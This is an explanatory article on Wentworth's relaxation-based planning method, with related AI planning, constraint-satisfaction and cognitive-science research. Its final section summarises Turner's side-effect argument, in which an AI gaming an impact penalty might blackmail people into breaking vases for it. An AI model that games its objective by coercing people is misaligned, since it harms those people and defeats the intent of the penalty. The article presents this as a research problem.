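# Relaxation-Based Search: John Wentworth's Model of General Problem Solving

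## Constraints, slack and the idea of relaxing a problem

Relaxation-based search is a planning method in which one ignores most of the conditions a plan must meet, solves the problem for the few hardest, and then adjusts the result until it meets the rest. John Wentworth described it under that name on 10 November 2021 in *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory*, a post on LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality and artificial intelligence. AI researchers were already building the technique into planning programs in the 1970s. Wentworth presented it as the way people plan in ordinary life, and later suggested that trained AI systems might come to use it too.

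The post opens with a trip to visit Wentworth's parents for Christmas. Wentworth books plane tickets online and doesn't think about how to reach the airport until a few days before the flight, because taking the train, booking a ride through an app or driving and parking would all work. The plan must still meet many conditions, called constraints, such as arriving two or three days before Christmas, reaching the airport an hour before take-off, keeping the cost down and packing a bag. The search space is the set of all candidate plans, including those that fail because the traveller arrives after the plane has left. A relaxation is a version of the problem with some constraints dropped or weakened. Someone who books the flight first is solving a relaxation that ignores almost everything except the date, time and price of the ticket.

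Dropping a constraint never rules out a plan that was already acceptable, so the set F of plans that meet every constraint lies inside the set R of plans that meet the relaxed list. The best plan in R is therefore at least as good as the best plan in F, and if R is empty, so is F. For example, if no affordable flight exists, no way of packing will make the trip possible. A good plan in R may not be close to any plan in F, so the method depends on how easily one can repair the relaxed solution.

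### Why not try whole plans?

The obvious alternative is babble and prune, which means generating whole candidate solutions, discarding the bad ones and repeating. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), Wentworth reports that many readers took "search" to mean this. Brainstorming follows the same pattern, and so does what designers call "flare and focus", which Wentworth had criticised in *Problem Solving with Mazes and Crayon* (2018).

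Babble and prune works well for choosing soap, since a shopper can try every brand. It fails on large problems because the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of variables, as Wentworth explains in *Everyday Lessons from High Dimensional Optimization*. With k options for each of n variables, there are kⁿ possible designs. Even a small footbridge has thousands of variables, and a hundred thousand variables with two options each give more combinations than the universe has electrons. A holiday that involves only twenty choices, with five options each, has about 95 trillion possible plans.

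Changing one thing at a time and keeping the improvements is better, but it also slows down as variables multiply. Wentworth compares it to how *E. coli* bacteria find food, by swimming in a random direction and continuing if the smell gets stronger. On a slope in n dimensions, only one of n perpendicular directions leads downhill, so roughly 1/n of the effort is useful, which is half in two dimensions and 0.1% in a thousand. Wentworth concedes that the model is simplistic, but someone who changes bridge struts at random will try hundreds of sound ones before reaching the failing one.

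Planners escape this because most real constraints are low-dimensional, meaning each involves only a few of the problem's variables. The rule about reaching the airport an hour early, for example, directly involves only the arrival and departure times. If the flight accounts for three of the holiday's twenty choices, the traveller has 125 combinations to compare for it. If the other seventeen choices also fall into groups of three or fewer, and the traveller can settle each group without changing earlier decisions, the total is at most 775 combinations instead of 95 trillion. The saving depends on both assumptions. If the traveller discovers late in the planning that the flight has to change, much of the work must be redone.

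Leon Lang, commenting on the 2022 post, objected that babbling still happens, only less visibly. A program that lists the open grocery stores must still go through a database of stores, and chess players do seem to try out candidate moves. Wentworth did not really dispute this, holding that babbling is fine inside a small subproblem and that the hard work is breaking the big problem into small ones. Wentworth added that the relevant quantity is, strictly, the fraction of the search space that solutions fill. A problem with a great many variables can still be solved by trial and error if most combinations work.

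### Two meanings of "taut"

To drop the easy constraints and keep the hard ones, a problem solver has to tell them apart. Wentworth calls the easy ones slack and the hard ones taut. The terms come from an earlier post, *Constraints & Slackness Reasoning Exercises* (online by September 2019), which uses them in a precise sense borrowed from optimization.

The exercises begin with a school chemistry reaction in which one mole of salicylic acid and one mole of acetic anhydride make one mole of aspirin (a mole is a unit for counting molecules). The most aspirin one can make, in moles, is therefore the smaller of the two available amounts. With one mole of acid and two of anhydride, one can make one mole of aspirin, with a mole of anhydride left over. An extra mole of acid would yield another mole of aspirin, while an extra mole of anhydride would yield none. The acid constraint is taut, meaning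 that it limits the output, and the anhydride constraint is slack. Economists call the gain from loosening a constraint by one unit its shadow price, which here is 1 for the acid and 0 for the anhydride.

These prices hold only near the starting point. Once the extra acid has been added, there are two moles of each ingredient, and adding more of only one achieves nothing. A card game in the exercises shows the same change happening gradually. Each turn, the player draws five cards and gets three units of mana, and each card costs one mana to play. If the deck is all attack cards, the player runs out of mana with two cards unplayed, so an Energy card, which costs one mana and returns two, is worth more than a card that draws extra cards. In a 25-card deck with two Energy cards, about 63% of hands contain neither, and mana is still the limit. With eight Energy cards in the deck, about 53% of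 hands contain at least two. In those hands, the player runs out of cards with mana left over, so a card that draws extra cards becomes the better addition.

One reader, a software engineer, pointed out that when two computer services pass work back and forth, each can look like the bottleneck in turn. Expanding only one makes the other look like the problem, because the limit comes from how they interact. Wentworth replied that an early draft had discussed how to find loosely coupled constraints, but the topic "quickly turned into the entire skill of model-building". This omission matters for relaxation too, because the method depends on being able to set some constraints aside without disturbing the others.

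The 2021 post uses the same terms with different meanings. A slack constraint is one the planner can ignore at first, because the plan will be easy to adjust later. A taut constraint is one the planner must deal with early, because it is hard to satisfy once the rest of the plan is fixed. Wentworth imagines a traveller who assumes the flight will be easy to arrange, then walks up to a service desk on 22 December and asks what is available.

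Tautness in the optimization sense measures how much the result would improve if the constraint were looser. In the planning sense, it measures the trouble caused by meeting the constraint late. The two often go together. A holiday flight is taut in both senses, since more money would buy a better one and a late buyer may find none at all. A holiday budget spent down to the last dollar is taut only in the optimization sense. Another hundred dollars would pay for a nicer hotel, so the budget has a positive shadow price, but a traveller who overshoots can switch to a cheaper room the week before. A passport that takes six weeks to renew is taut only in the planning sense. Once it is renewed, a longer period of validity adds nothing to the trip, so its shadow price is zero, but a traveller who discovers a week before departure that it has expired cannot go. The planning sense determines what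 to keep in the relaxed problem.

### Lists of hard and easy things

Between the exercises and the 2021 post, Wentworth applied the idea to the economy. *Constraints and Slackness as a Worldview Generator* (January 2020) proposes picking a very general resource, working out what would follow if it were scarce or plentiful, and checking the predictions against prices and technology in many industries. If capital is scarce, for example, one expects high returns on investment and people doing work that machines could do. Related posts apply this method to particular resources, and LessWrong's *Coordination & Constraint* collection includes Wentworth's pieces on coordination, transportation and interfaces.

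*Coordination as a Scarce Resource* is the example Wentworth later singled out. It describes people who would gladly cooperate but fail to connect. A car dealer's marketing staff advertise particular cars, and the salespeople do not know which. During the American invasion of Grenada in the 1980s, the army and the marines had incompatible radios, so an officer had to walk to a pay phone and call through Fort Bragg to reach the other force. Wentworth judges how taut such constraints are by what people earn for relaxing them. Entrepreneurs, managers, investment bankers and property developers all coordinate others for a living, and all are well paid. Google, Amazon and Uber grew large by matching one group of people with another. Wentworth suggests that coordination became a tighter constraint because travel and communication became cheap, which loosened other limits, while the human brain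 stayed the same.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Wentworth chose the occupations because they came to mind, and high pay has other possible sources. A commenter suggested credentials, land, money and legal privileges, among others, any of which might be the scarce thing that a developer or banker sells. Pay is also evidence for only one of the two meanings of "taut". It tells us about shadow prices, but does not show that coordination is hard to add to a plan late, which is what a planner needs to know.

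The 2021 post provides that step through examples. A founder who assumes that customers will be easy to find, or that specialists will readily share what they know, has ignored problems that are expensive to fix later. Material goods are Wentworth's standard example of an abundant resource. With a reasonable budget, a founder can usually assume that anything sold at Walmart or Home Depot will be easy to get, and leave such goods out of the first version of a business plan. These examples give the planner a starting guess about which constraints to keep and which to drop. They are most useful where the common guess is wrong, and Wentworth thinks that people who have never run a business usually underestimate how hard coordination is.

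Wentworth developed the method in public over about two years. In a talk on 28 June 2020, published that July as a transcript titled *Mazes and Duality* (johnswentworth and Bird Concept, 2020), Wentworth used mazes to show how a search for solutions and a search for constraints can guide each other. When asked for a real-life example, Wentworth promised to write a post on the subject "at some point". The November 2021 post covered that subject, and in August 2022 Wentworth applied the idea to AI systems.

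### A first draft or an estimate

A relaxed problem can help in two ways. Wentworth's 2022 post calls both "heuristics", meaning rules or estimates that direct a search towards promising parts of the search space.

In the holiday trip, the relaxed solution is a first draft. The traveller keeps the flight and builds the rest of the plan around it. Wentworth's other example is someone with a crowded calendar who needs to go to the grocery store. Time is the taut constraint, so the planner first looks for an open slot and then picks a store near the appointments on either side. Frozen food has to go straight home, so the planner moves the trip to the end of the day. The first draft was still useful because it reduced a large space of plans to a few openings in the calendar.

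Someone in a maze can also use a relaxation to estimate the distance to the exit. Without the walls, the shortest route is a straight line. That line is useless as a draft because it runs through the walls, but no real path can be shorter. From a junction three squares west and four squares north of the exit, for example, the line is five squares long, so any real path is at least five. This holds because F lies inside R, so the best relaxed solution is always at least as good as the best real one. A search program can compute this estimate at every junction and explore the promising ones first. The estimate doesn't show how much longer the real path is, and sometimes it favors the wrong direction. A reader of the 2018 maze post mentioned the hedge maze at Egeskov Castle in Denmark, where visitors who keep choosing the path that seems to lead towards the goal walk in a loop.

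Both uses come from older work on AI. *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) describes ABSTRIPS, a modified version of the earlier planner STRIPS that uses relaxed plans as drafts. ABSTRIPS ranks the preconditions of actions by how critical they are, makes a plan that satisfies only the most critical ones, and then adds the others level by level. Sacerdoti reported significant gains in problem-solving power. The use of relaxed problems for estimates goes back at least to Pearl's *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics*, which derives well-known heuristics by deleting constraints and solving what remains. Hansson, Mayer and Yung call this "problem relaxation by constraint deletion" and use it to produce admissible heuristics, which never overestimate the remaining cost. With such an estimate, the path-finding algorithm A* can still guarantee the best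 solution. A draft offers no such guarantee, because a planner who commits to a flight stops considering the alternatives.

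## Solving the hard part first and restoring the rest

Written out as steps, the planning in Wentworth's holiday example looks like this:

1. List the constraints that the plan must meet.
2. Estimate which ones are taut, meaning hard to meet late.
3. Find a partial plan that meets those constraints alone.
4. Hold that partial plan fixed.
5. Add the other constraints back, one or a few at a time, and fill in the plan to meet them.
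6. If one of them proves impossible to meet, return to step 3 and find a different partial plan. If the same constraint keeps causing failures, return to step 2 and treat it as taut.

Suppose someone organising a one-day workshop must choose a date, a hall, a main speaker, a caterer, a photographer and a printer. With ten options for each, there are 1,000,000 possible plans. The organiser expects the hall and the speaker to cause the most trouble, because both must be free on the same day. They therefore start with the date, hall and speaker, which have only 1,000 combinations. Once those are settled, each remaining decision takes at most ten checks, such as whether a caterer can serve lunch in that hall on that day. The three remaining decisions add at most 30 checks, for a total of at most 1,030.

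As with the holiday, the saving depends on low-dimensional constraints. Here, each restored constraint must link one open decision to the part already fixed. If the caterer, photographer and printer all had to suit one another, the organiser would face another 1,000 combinations instead of 30 checks. A total budget is even harder to handle because it involves all six decisions. Organisers usually set aside a sum for each item, which turns one large constraint into six small ones but rules out some affordable plans, such as an expensive caterer paired with a cheap photographer.

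A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post, an undergraduate in a reinforcement learning lab, recognised this assumption from AI research. A Markov decision process is a model of decision-making in which each action leads from one state of the world to another with some probability. In a factored one, the state is a set of variables, each of which depends directly on only a few others. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million possible states, but if each variable depends on three others, a table of 160 probabilities can describe what one action does. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* gives a learning algorithm whose running time grows with the size of such tables rather than the number of states. However, the algorithm has to be given a map of which variables depend on which and a method for approximate planning. It therefore shows that low-dimensional structure makes a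 world easier to learn about, but not how much easier it makes planning.

The commenter found two other simplifications in the holiday example. Every way of reaching the airport ends in the same place, so "be at the airport" can serve as a subgoal, and the traveller can put off choosing between the train and a car. The exact wake-up time doesn't matter as long as it is early enough, so the traveller can treat all such times as equivalent.

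### The price of a wrong guess

Suppose the organiser has a partial plan and three constraints left to restore, each with a 0.9 chance of being possible to meet. The chance that all three can be met is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so the organiser should expect to need about 1.4 attempts. If the organiser has misjudged one constraint and its chance is really 0.2, the chance of meeting all three falls to about 0.16 and the expected number of attempts rises to about 6.2, more than four times as many.

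Repeated attempts may still take little work if the planning is only on paper. Even if every attempt repeated the whole search, 6.2 attempts would take about 6,400 checks, far fewer than a million. Failed attempts do more damage when the organiser has already acted on the partial plan. An organiser who has paid a deposit on the hall and bought the speaker's plane ticket loses both each time an attempt fails, and may run out of money before the second attempt.

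These figures assume that the three constraints are met or missed independently, and that each attempt's chance of success is unrelated to how earlier attempts went. Either assumption may be wrong. If every caterer in town is closed in August, all the August plans will fail for the same reason, and trying another hall won't help. But an organiser who finds out why a plan failed can avoid the same fault next time, and may need fewer attempts than calculated.

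### Measuring how constrained a problem is

Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues (1996), in *The Constrainedness of Search*, give a more exact meaning to "hard to satisfy". Their measure, written κ (kappa), compares the number of solutions with the size of the search space:

κ = 1 − log₂⟨Sol⟩ / N

Here N is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidate plans, and ⟨Sol⟩ is the average number of solutions over a family of similar problems. κ is 0 if every candidate works, 1 if there is one solution on average, and greater than 1 if there is less than one on average.

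Each constraint's contribution to κ depends on its tightness p, the fraction it rules out of all the combinations of its own variables. For a problem built from separate constraints, κ is the sum of −log₂(1 − p) over the constraints, divided by N. The workshop has a million plans, so N is about 19.9. A constraint that rules out half the combinations adds 1 to the sum, while one that rules out 99% adds 6.6. Five of the looser constraints leave about 31,000 plans and give a κ of 0.25. Three of the tighter ones leave one plan on average and give a κ of 1.

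Problems with a low κ are usually easy because almost any sensible guess works. Problems with a high κ usually have no solution, and a search program can often establish this quickly. The difficult ones tend to lie near the boundary between the two, which Gent and colleagues place between about 0.75 and 1 for the kinds of problem they examined. One of these kinds is 3-satisfiability, in which variables must be set to true or false so that many conditions hold, each involving three variables. Random 3-satisfiability problems switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable at about 4.24 conditions per variable, where κ is 0.82. The search is hardest there, even though every condition is low-dimensional and rules out only one combination in eight. So for relaxation to work, constraints must each involve few variables and also overlap little enough that the planner can satisfy some without violating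 others.

In planning, too, a constraint can be tight without being taut. Say the traveller wants to reach the airport between one and two hours before take-off. Most pairs of arrival and departure times violate this constraint, so it is tight. But whichever flight the traveller books, some arrival time will suit it, so the constraint is slack. The planner needs to know how constrained the remaining problem will be once part of the plan is fixed.

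Gent and colleagues tested a search rule that does measure this. At each step, the program estimates κ for the problem that would remain without each undecided variable, then picks the one that leaves the lowest κ. On random problems with 20 variables and ten options per variable, this took fewer checks on average than a standard rule that picks the variable with the fewest options left. The advantage was greatest near the boundary. But calculating κ at every step is slow, so the program was not necessarily faster.

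The measure is a limited guide to a single plan because it describes a family of problems, and an organiser with one workshop to run may not know which family their problem belongs to. The number of solutions also doesn't fully explain difficulty. *A New Look at the Easy-Hard-Easy Pattern of Combinatorial Search Difficulty* reports that, for some search methods, problems went from easy to hard and back to easy as constraints were added, even when the number of solutions stayed the same.

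### When can a planner finish an abstract plan?

Sacerdoti's ABSTRIPS automated much of this procedure by ranking preconditions. Yang, Tenenberg and Woods explain in *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning* that researchers traditionally thought of the highest-ranked conditions as "those most difficult to achieve". Their example, decades before Wentworth's, is someone in Toronto who plans the flight to a conference in Sydney before the trip to the airport.

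For example, a robot must get to the next room and leave the door between the rooms closed, as it is now. At the abstract level, the planner ignores the state of the door, so the plan has one step: go to the next room. At the detailed level, that step fails because the door is closed, so the planner adds "open the door" before it. The planner also adds "close the door" after it, so that the door ends up closed as required.

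Yang and colleagues prove that if a complete plan exists, there is also an abstract plan that the planner can extend into a complete one without undoing the conditions it has already achieved. This holds for any ranking, even a bad one, so the result doesn't help in choosing a ranking. It also doesn't guarantee that the first abstract plan the planner finds can be extended this way.

That stronger guarantee is the downward refinement property, which Bacchus and Yang (1991) characterised for planners like ABSTRIPS in *The Downward Refinement Property*. A hierarchy has this property if, whenever a complete solution exists, the planner can turn every abstract solution into a complete one without going back to choose another. The robot's hierarchy has it if the robot can always open the door. If the door might be locked and the key is in a third room that the robot can reach only by a different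 route, the planner may have to abandon its one-step plan.

Most hierarchies lack the property, so Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, calculate the expected amount of search when a planner can refine any given abstract plan to the next level with probability p. If a problem's solution has eight steps, with ten possible actions at each step, a planner that tries whole sequences has 100 million to search. With three levels, whose plans have two, four and eight steps, the planner instead fills seven gaps (one, then two, then four), each with a two-step sequence. Each gap has 100 possible sequences, so the planner searches 700 in all if it never has to go back.

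If it sometimes does, the answer depends on p. With ten possible refinements for each plan, and at least one route to a complete solution, their formula gives these totals:

| Chance that the planner can refine an abstract plan | Expected number of sequences searched |
|---|---|
| 1 | 700 |
| 0.9 | about 1,200 |
| 0.5 | about 3,300 |
| 0.2 | about 4,800 |
| Close to 0 | about 3,400 |

Intermediate values of p are the worst for the planner. When p is high, it meets few dead ends, and when p is very low, it meets many, but most appear immediately. In between, a plan can get through a level or two before failing, after the planner has done a good deal of work on it. More levels make this worse. Bacchus and Yang also find that it is usually better for the chance of failure to be highest at the top of the hierarchy. For the workshop, this means restoring the constraint with a 0.2 chance before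 the two with a 0.9 chance, so that a plan that is going to fail does so early.

All five totals in the table are far below 100 million, but they assume that the planner can fill each gap separately. If the last four gaps interact, it must search for all eight steps at once, which again means 100 million sequences. Bacchus and Yang conclude that the most important feature of an abstraction is that it breaks a problem into smaller, independent parts. In experiments with ABSTRIPS and a related planner, AbTweak, they found that abstraction sped up the search only when most abstract plans could be refined, and otherwise sometimes slowed it down. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* traces a similar failure to the program's ranking method, which assumes that the preconditions it treats as details are independent of each other.

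A human planner needs more than a list of constraints that are each easy to restore, because restoring all of them together may be impossible.

### Do people plan this way?

Wentworth claims that people naturally plan this way, but he supports the claim only with familiar examples. The best experimental evidence on this point comes from *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022), which proposes that people plan with a simplified picture of a problem and that they choose this picture by weighing its usefulness against its complexity.

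In the main task, participants moved a dot through a maze on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had a cross-shaped wall in the centre and seven blue obstacles, all visible from the start. The model scores a simplified maze by finding the best route through it, testing that route in the real maze, and subtracting one point for each obstacle included. Each step also loses one point, so an obstacle is worth including only if ignoring it would add more than one step.

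In the first experiment, 161 participants each completed 12 mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers divided the 84 obstacles into those the model would probably include and those it would probably leave out. This division matched the split between high and low awareness ratings better than chance would explain (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶), though not perfectly.

To check whether people simply remember the obstacles they passed, Ho and colleagues built mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but still determined which route was best. After each maze, 78 participants saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to say which was real. The model predicted their accuracy and confidence, even after the researchers accounted for the answers of two control groups. One group of 88 people had seen the same patterns while doing an unrelated task, and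 another of 80 had followed a trail along someone else's route without having to plan one. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until the participant pointed at them with the mouse, and the model predicted which ones people would look at and for how long.

Across all the planning experiments, which had 825 participants in total, a fitted version of the model accounted for 30% to 87% of the variation in average responses to different obstacles, depending on the measure. When the researchers compared the model with ten other explanations, including distance from the route and a search over sequences of moves, it was always among the two most useful predictors.

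This is good evidence that people leave things out when they plan, but not that they do so because they expect those things to be easy. In these mazes, people ignored obstacles that made no difference to the route, and they never had to come back and deal with them. Wentworth's method instead postpones constraints that matter but will be easy to meet later, such as packing a bag for a trip. Researchers could test his claim with a task in which every constraint matters but some are much easier to meet late, and see whether people postpone those.

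The model also doesn't explain how people find a good simplification. The researchers computed its predictions by solving each maze with every possible subset of the seven obstacles, 128 in all, and they say this isn't meant to describe how people think. Finding a simplification this way would take a person more effort than solving the original maze.

Ho, Cohen and Griffiths later proposed, in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, that people avoid two kinds of mental effort: keeping track of details and switching from one simplified picture to another. They tested this in two online studies that let participants choose between different kinds of simplification. Switching matters in the last step of the procedure, when a planner discovers that a supposedly easy constraint is hard and has to think about the problem differently. If switching takes a lot of effort, people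 may keep repairing a bad partial plan after it would have been easier to start again.

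## Deciding what to tackle first and finding the hard constraints

Someone with a $1,000 holiday budget might start by choosing a hotel for four nights at $150 a night. If the flights then turn out to cost $800, only $200 is left for everything else, and the hotel search was a waste of time. Wentworth uses this budget and airfare in *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory* to argue for starting with the hardest part of a problem. Hard parts rule out the most options, so they largely determine the whole plan. A planner who starts with an easy part will probably have to redo it.

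One reader knew this approach from translating songs. Some lines depend on wordplay or a culture-specific idea, and the translator is lucky to find even one version that fits the tune. It makes sense to translate those lines first, then make the easier lines rhyme with them. If nothing works for the hard lines, the rest may not be worth translating.

Wentworth allows some exceptions. An easy task can build confidence or produce something useful for other projects. Starting with one also makes sense when the planner doesn't know which parts are hard. Someone renovating a house for the first time might begin by repainting a cupboard and discover that the wall behind it is damp.

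### How likely to fail, and how long to find out?

A "hard" task may be one that is likely to fail or one that takes a long time. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, separates the two in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* and recommends starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time. He used to do the easy parts of a project first, and often reached a hard part that forced him to scrap the whole plan. But he thinks always starting with the hardest part is also a mistake. A long calculation of a familiar kind may feel harder than a short task of a new kind, yet the short task is more likely to make the project fail and takes less time to check.

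An exact rule exists for projects in which every task must succeed and the first failure ends the work. If the tasks fail independently and each shows its result only at the end, the expected time is lowest when they run in increasing order of:

duration ÷ probability of failure

Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues (2021), in *Time-critical testing and search problems*, credit this rule to Mitten and Boothroyd in 1960 and Kadane in 1969, who found it independently. The case of two tasks shows why it works. If they have durations t₁ and t₂ and failure probabilities q₁ and q₂, starting with task 1 takes t₁ + (1 − q₁)t₂ on average, because task 2 goes ahead only if task 1 succeeds. Starting with task 2 takes t₂ + (1 − q₂)t₁. The first total is smaller when t₁/q₁ is less than t₂/q₂. For a longer list, one can keep swapping neighbouring tasks that are in the wrong order until no such pairs are left.

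Suppose a project includes a four-week task that fails 70% of the time, so its ratio of duration to failure probability is 5.7. A one-week task that fails 5% of the time has a ratio of 20, so it should go second. That order takes 4.3 weeks on average, against 4.8 for the reverse. If the one-week task fails 30% of the time, its ratio is only 3.3 and it should go first, which takes 3.8 weeks on average instead of 4.3. The four-week task is still longer and riskier, but the one-week task has a 30% chance of making those four weeks of work unnecessary. If both tasks succeed, the project takes five weeks in either order, so the rule saves time only on projects that fail.

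In one of Steinhardt's examples, a 30-minute task has a 10% chance of failing and a four-hour task has a 60% chance. The rule puts the short task first, which makes the average time spent 246 minutes instead of 252. Steinhardt also considers tasks that can fail at any moment, where each task's risk stays constant from minute to minute. The long task should then go first, but this only lowers the average from about 170 minutes to about 169. The order hardly matters in this example, so it does little harm that researchers can only guess at such probabilities.

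Checking whether a task is feasible before doing it can save much more time. Steinhardt calls this de-risking. For example, a team that needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and look at them before preparing the rest. Suppose a half-week trial has a 60% chance of showing that the four-week task will fail, which leaves only a 10% chance that the task fails later. If the team runs the trial first, then the one-week task with the 30% risk, and then the four-week task, the average time spent on the project falls from 3.8 weeks to about 2, though a successful project takes half a week longer. Steinhardt went from little progress in over a year to finishing a project every four months, but he says other changes also contributed.

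The rule is harder to extend to tasks that affect one another. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reports that finding the best order is NP-complete if the failures are not independent, so no known method solves every large case quickly. It also gives a different rule for cases where only one of several approaches has to work, which is to divide each duration by the chance of success and start with the lowest result. A one-week idea with a 10% chance of working therefore goes before a four-week idea with a 30% chance.

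Neither rule covers Wentworth's hotel example, in which the traveller successfully chooses a hotel but then has too little money left for the flight. A planner has to consider both how likely each task is to fail and how much each decision restricts the others.

Computer scientists have tested similar advice on search programs. In 1980, Haralick and Elliott proposed the fail-first principle: "To succeed, try first where you are most likely to fail." Smith and Grant tested it in 1998 with four rules for choosing the next variable, each designed to fail earlier than the last, and found that the most aggressive rule did worst. In *Failing First*, Beck, Prosser and Wallace traced this result to a programming error that rounded fractions to whole numbers. Once they fixed it, the most aggressive rule tied for best. When they switched to an algorithm that also checks the undecided variables against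 one another after each choice, each successive rule reduced the work. How much failing early helps therefore depends on the search method.

### Helping when someone else has the hard part

Several people often work on a problem at once, and most of them are not working on its hardest part. Wentworth wrote a parable about this, posted on LessWrong in February 2025. Seven friends in San Francisco are planning a drive to a hotel in Los Angeles, before online maps existed. Alice looks for the main route and eventually chooses the I-5 highway, which runs inland.

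Meanwhile, one friend finds a route from Monterey to San Luis Obispo, and another finds a gas station in Paso Robles, near the coast. A third works forwards from San Francisco and a fourth works backwards from the hotel, each heading roughly towards the other city. Alice's choice makes the work of all four useless. The fifth friend buys snacks, which are useful on any route. The sixth notices that there are only a couple of easy ways through the mountains north of Los Angeles, on I-5 and by the coast, and plans a route to the hotel from each.

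Wentworth argues that a solution to a side problem must fit the solution to the main one, which the person working on the side problem usually doesn't know yet. Alice, who is choosing the highway, has more freedom than whoever is choosing the gas station, because another gas station is easier to find than another highway. Work that doesn't fit is useless, so Wentworth advises people to choose side problems whose solutions will be useful in most cases. A commenter replied that someone who thinks Alice has a 65% chance of choosing I-5 could reasonably plan for I-5 alone. Wentworth agreed, but said the hard case is when nobody knows what the options are.

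For that case, Wentworth had already suggested working on "robust bottlenecks", subproblems that stand in the way of many different plans. The example in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022) is someone in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier, which nobody yet knew how to do. Wentworth would have worked on building prototypes quickly and on ways to see the electric fields and charges inside strange materials. Those tools would have helped with many designs, and might have revealed the importance of very pure silicon. But Wentworth chose them with hindsight, and robust bottlenecks are harder to recognise without it.

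Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the parable assumes a field with one big central problem. He argued that in many fields, most work consists of making small components slightly better, and that these improvements mostly don't interfere with each other. His examples included medicine, mechanical engineering, computer chess, improving AI systems with current methods, and solving satisfiability problems such as 3-satisfiability. Wentworth replied that these fields had big central problems too, but researchers have already solved them, leaving only the small ones. Greenblatt thought progress was more continuous than that. He accepted that a new paradigm can make earlier work useless, but said this doesn't happen often in many fields.

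The history of SAT solving gives some support to both accounts. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre et al., 2023) describes a breakthrough around 2000, when new programs solved some industrial problems up to a hundred times faster than any other approach. Two decades of smaller improvements followed. The breakthrough fits Wentworth's account, and the later improvements fit Greenblatt's. A mechanical engineer who joined the discussion made a similar distinction within engineering, saying that the bottleneck for a new product such as a surgical robot is usually working out what it has to do, whereas progress in standardised fields may depend on many small things.

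In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much computing power various improvements save when training language models. They estimate that by 2023, better methods had made training 3,360 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older type of neural network. Switching from LSTMs to transformers, the type now in general use, accounts for a factor of 352, and balancing model size and training data better accounts for another factor of 3.7. Together they account for a factor of about 1,300, which leaves only 2.6 for all the other improvements counted. These figures are extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2023.

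Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements overlap. Multiplying the separate gains in their small-scale experiments predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but combining the changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. These results favor Wentworth's view that a few central advances matter most. They don't show that side work is usually worthless, because the study did not track how many improvements to older networks remained useful after the switch to transformers.

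Much of the exchange was about AI safety. Wentworth expects a paradigm shift to make much of today's work obsolete, while Greenblatt thinks this may not happen before AI systems can replace people at all mental work.

### Finding constraints through failure

In an unfamiliar field, a planner has to discover which constraints are taut. Wentworth's example is putting an object into orbit without a big rocket, starting from no knowledge of the subject. The first step is to list some simple ideas, even bad ones:

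- Lift the object to the edge of space with a weather balloon, then use a small rocket.
- Fire it from an enormous gun.
- Build a tower up to space and throw the object off the top.
- Spin it very fast on a long tether and let go.

The balloon and the tower both get the object to space, but it falls back down because it isn't moving sideways fast enough. Wentworth concludes that height is a slack constraint and sideways speed a taut one. So the planner can ignore height for now, perhaps by imagining a 100 km tower to be added later, and look for ways to reach the necessary speed.

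The post gives that speed as about 32 times the speed of sound, which is too high. A low orbit needs about 7.8 km/s, or roughly 23 times the speed of sound at sea level. The post's figure is close to escape velocity, about 11.2 km/s, at which an object leaves the Earth altogether. The lesson still holds, because lifting a kilogram by 100 km takes about 1 megajoule, while giving it orbital speed takes about 30.

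The general procedure is a loop:

1. Try a simple solution and see where it fails.
2. Generalise the failure into a constraint, and look for loopholes in it.
3. Try to turn a loophole into a full solution, and see where that fails.
4. Return to step 2.

As the loop continues, the planner learns which constraints block many different ideas and which are easy to get around. These judgments may not carry over to other kinds of solution. Air resistance is a modest problem for a rocket, which accelerates mostly above the thickest air. But a gun on the ground fires its projectile through that air at full speed, so a planner who has set air resistance aside may spend a long time on guns before noticing the problem. Wentworth said in 2020 that the orbit exercise had led to a neat method not seen elsewhere, but did not describe it in the talk or the later post.

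The second step saves the most work. Steinhardt gives the example of an approach with three steps and ten ways of doing each, which makes 1,000 combinations. A failed attempt rules out only one of them, but finding out why it failed may rule out hundreds. Steinhardt once spent months trying different approaches before he realised that they all failed for the same reason, though he had enough evidence to see this after a couple of weeks.

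Modern SAT solvers do this automatically. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the program works out which choices caused it and adds a condition that forbids that combination. Suppose a problem has ten true-or-false variables, and the contradiction arises only because the second is true and the seventh is false. The new condition rules out 256 of the 1,024 possible assignments. As Fichte and colleagues explain, older solvers without this step could hit the same contradiction several times.

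A program can also use failures to estimate which constraints are taut. Some search programs give each constraint a weight based on how often it has caused a failure, and use the weights to decide which variable to set next. *Evaluating and Improving Modern Variable and Revision Ordering Strategies in CSPs* (Balafoutis and Stergiou, 2010) compared failure-based methods with others on a wide range of problems and found them generally more efficient.

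People can generalise too far from a failure, whereas a SAT solver's new condition always follows from the original ones. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner posted an argument that there was no clean way to make an AI system avoid side effects. If the system loses points for every broken vase, it will try to stop people from breaking vases. If it loses points only for damage that counts as its own fault, it may blackmail people into breaking vases for it. *Problem relaxation as a tactic* describes how Turner got around this by asking what would make the problem easy.

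Unlimited computing power did not seem to help, but a complete description of human preferences did. With that, one could define harmful impact as a loss of people's ability to get what they want. Nobody has such a description, so Turner proposed penalising any change in the system's ability to achieve a range of goals. The original argument had assumed that a solution must list side effects and assign blame for them, but Turner's proposal did neither. Turner later acknowledged that the proposal has loopholes.

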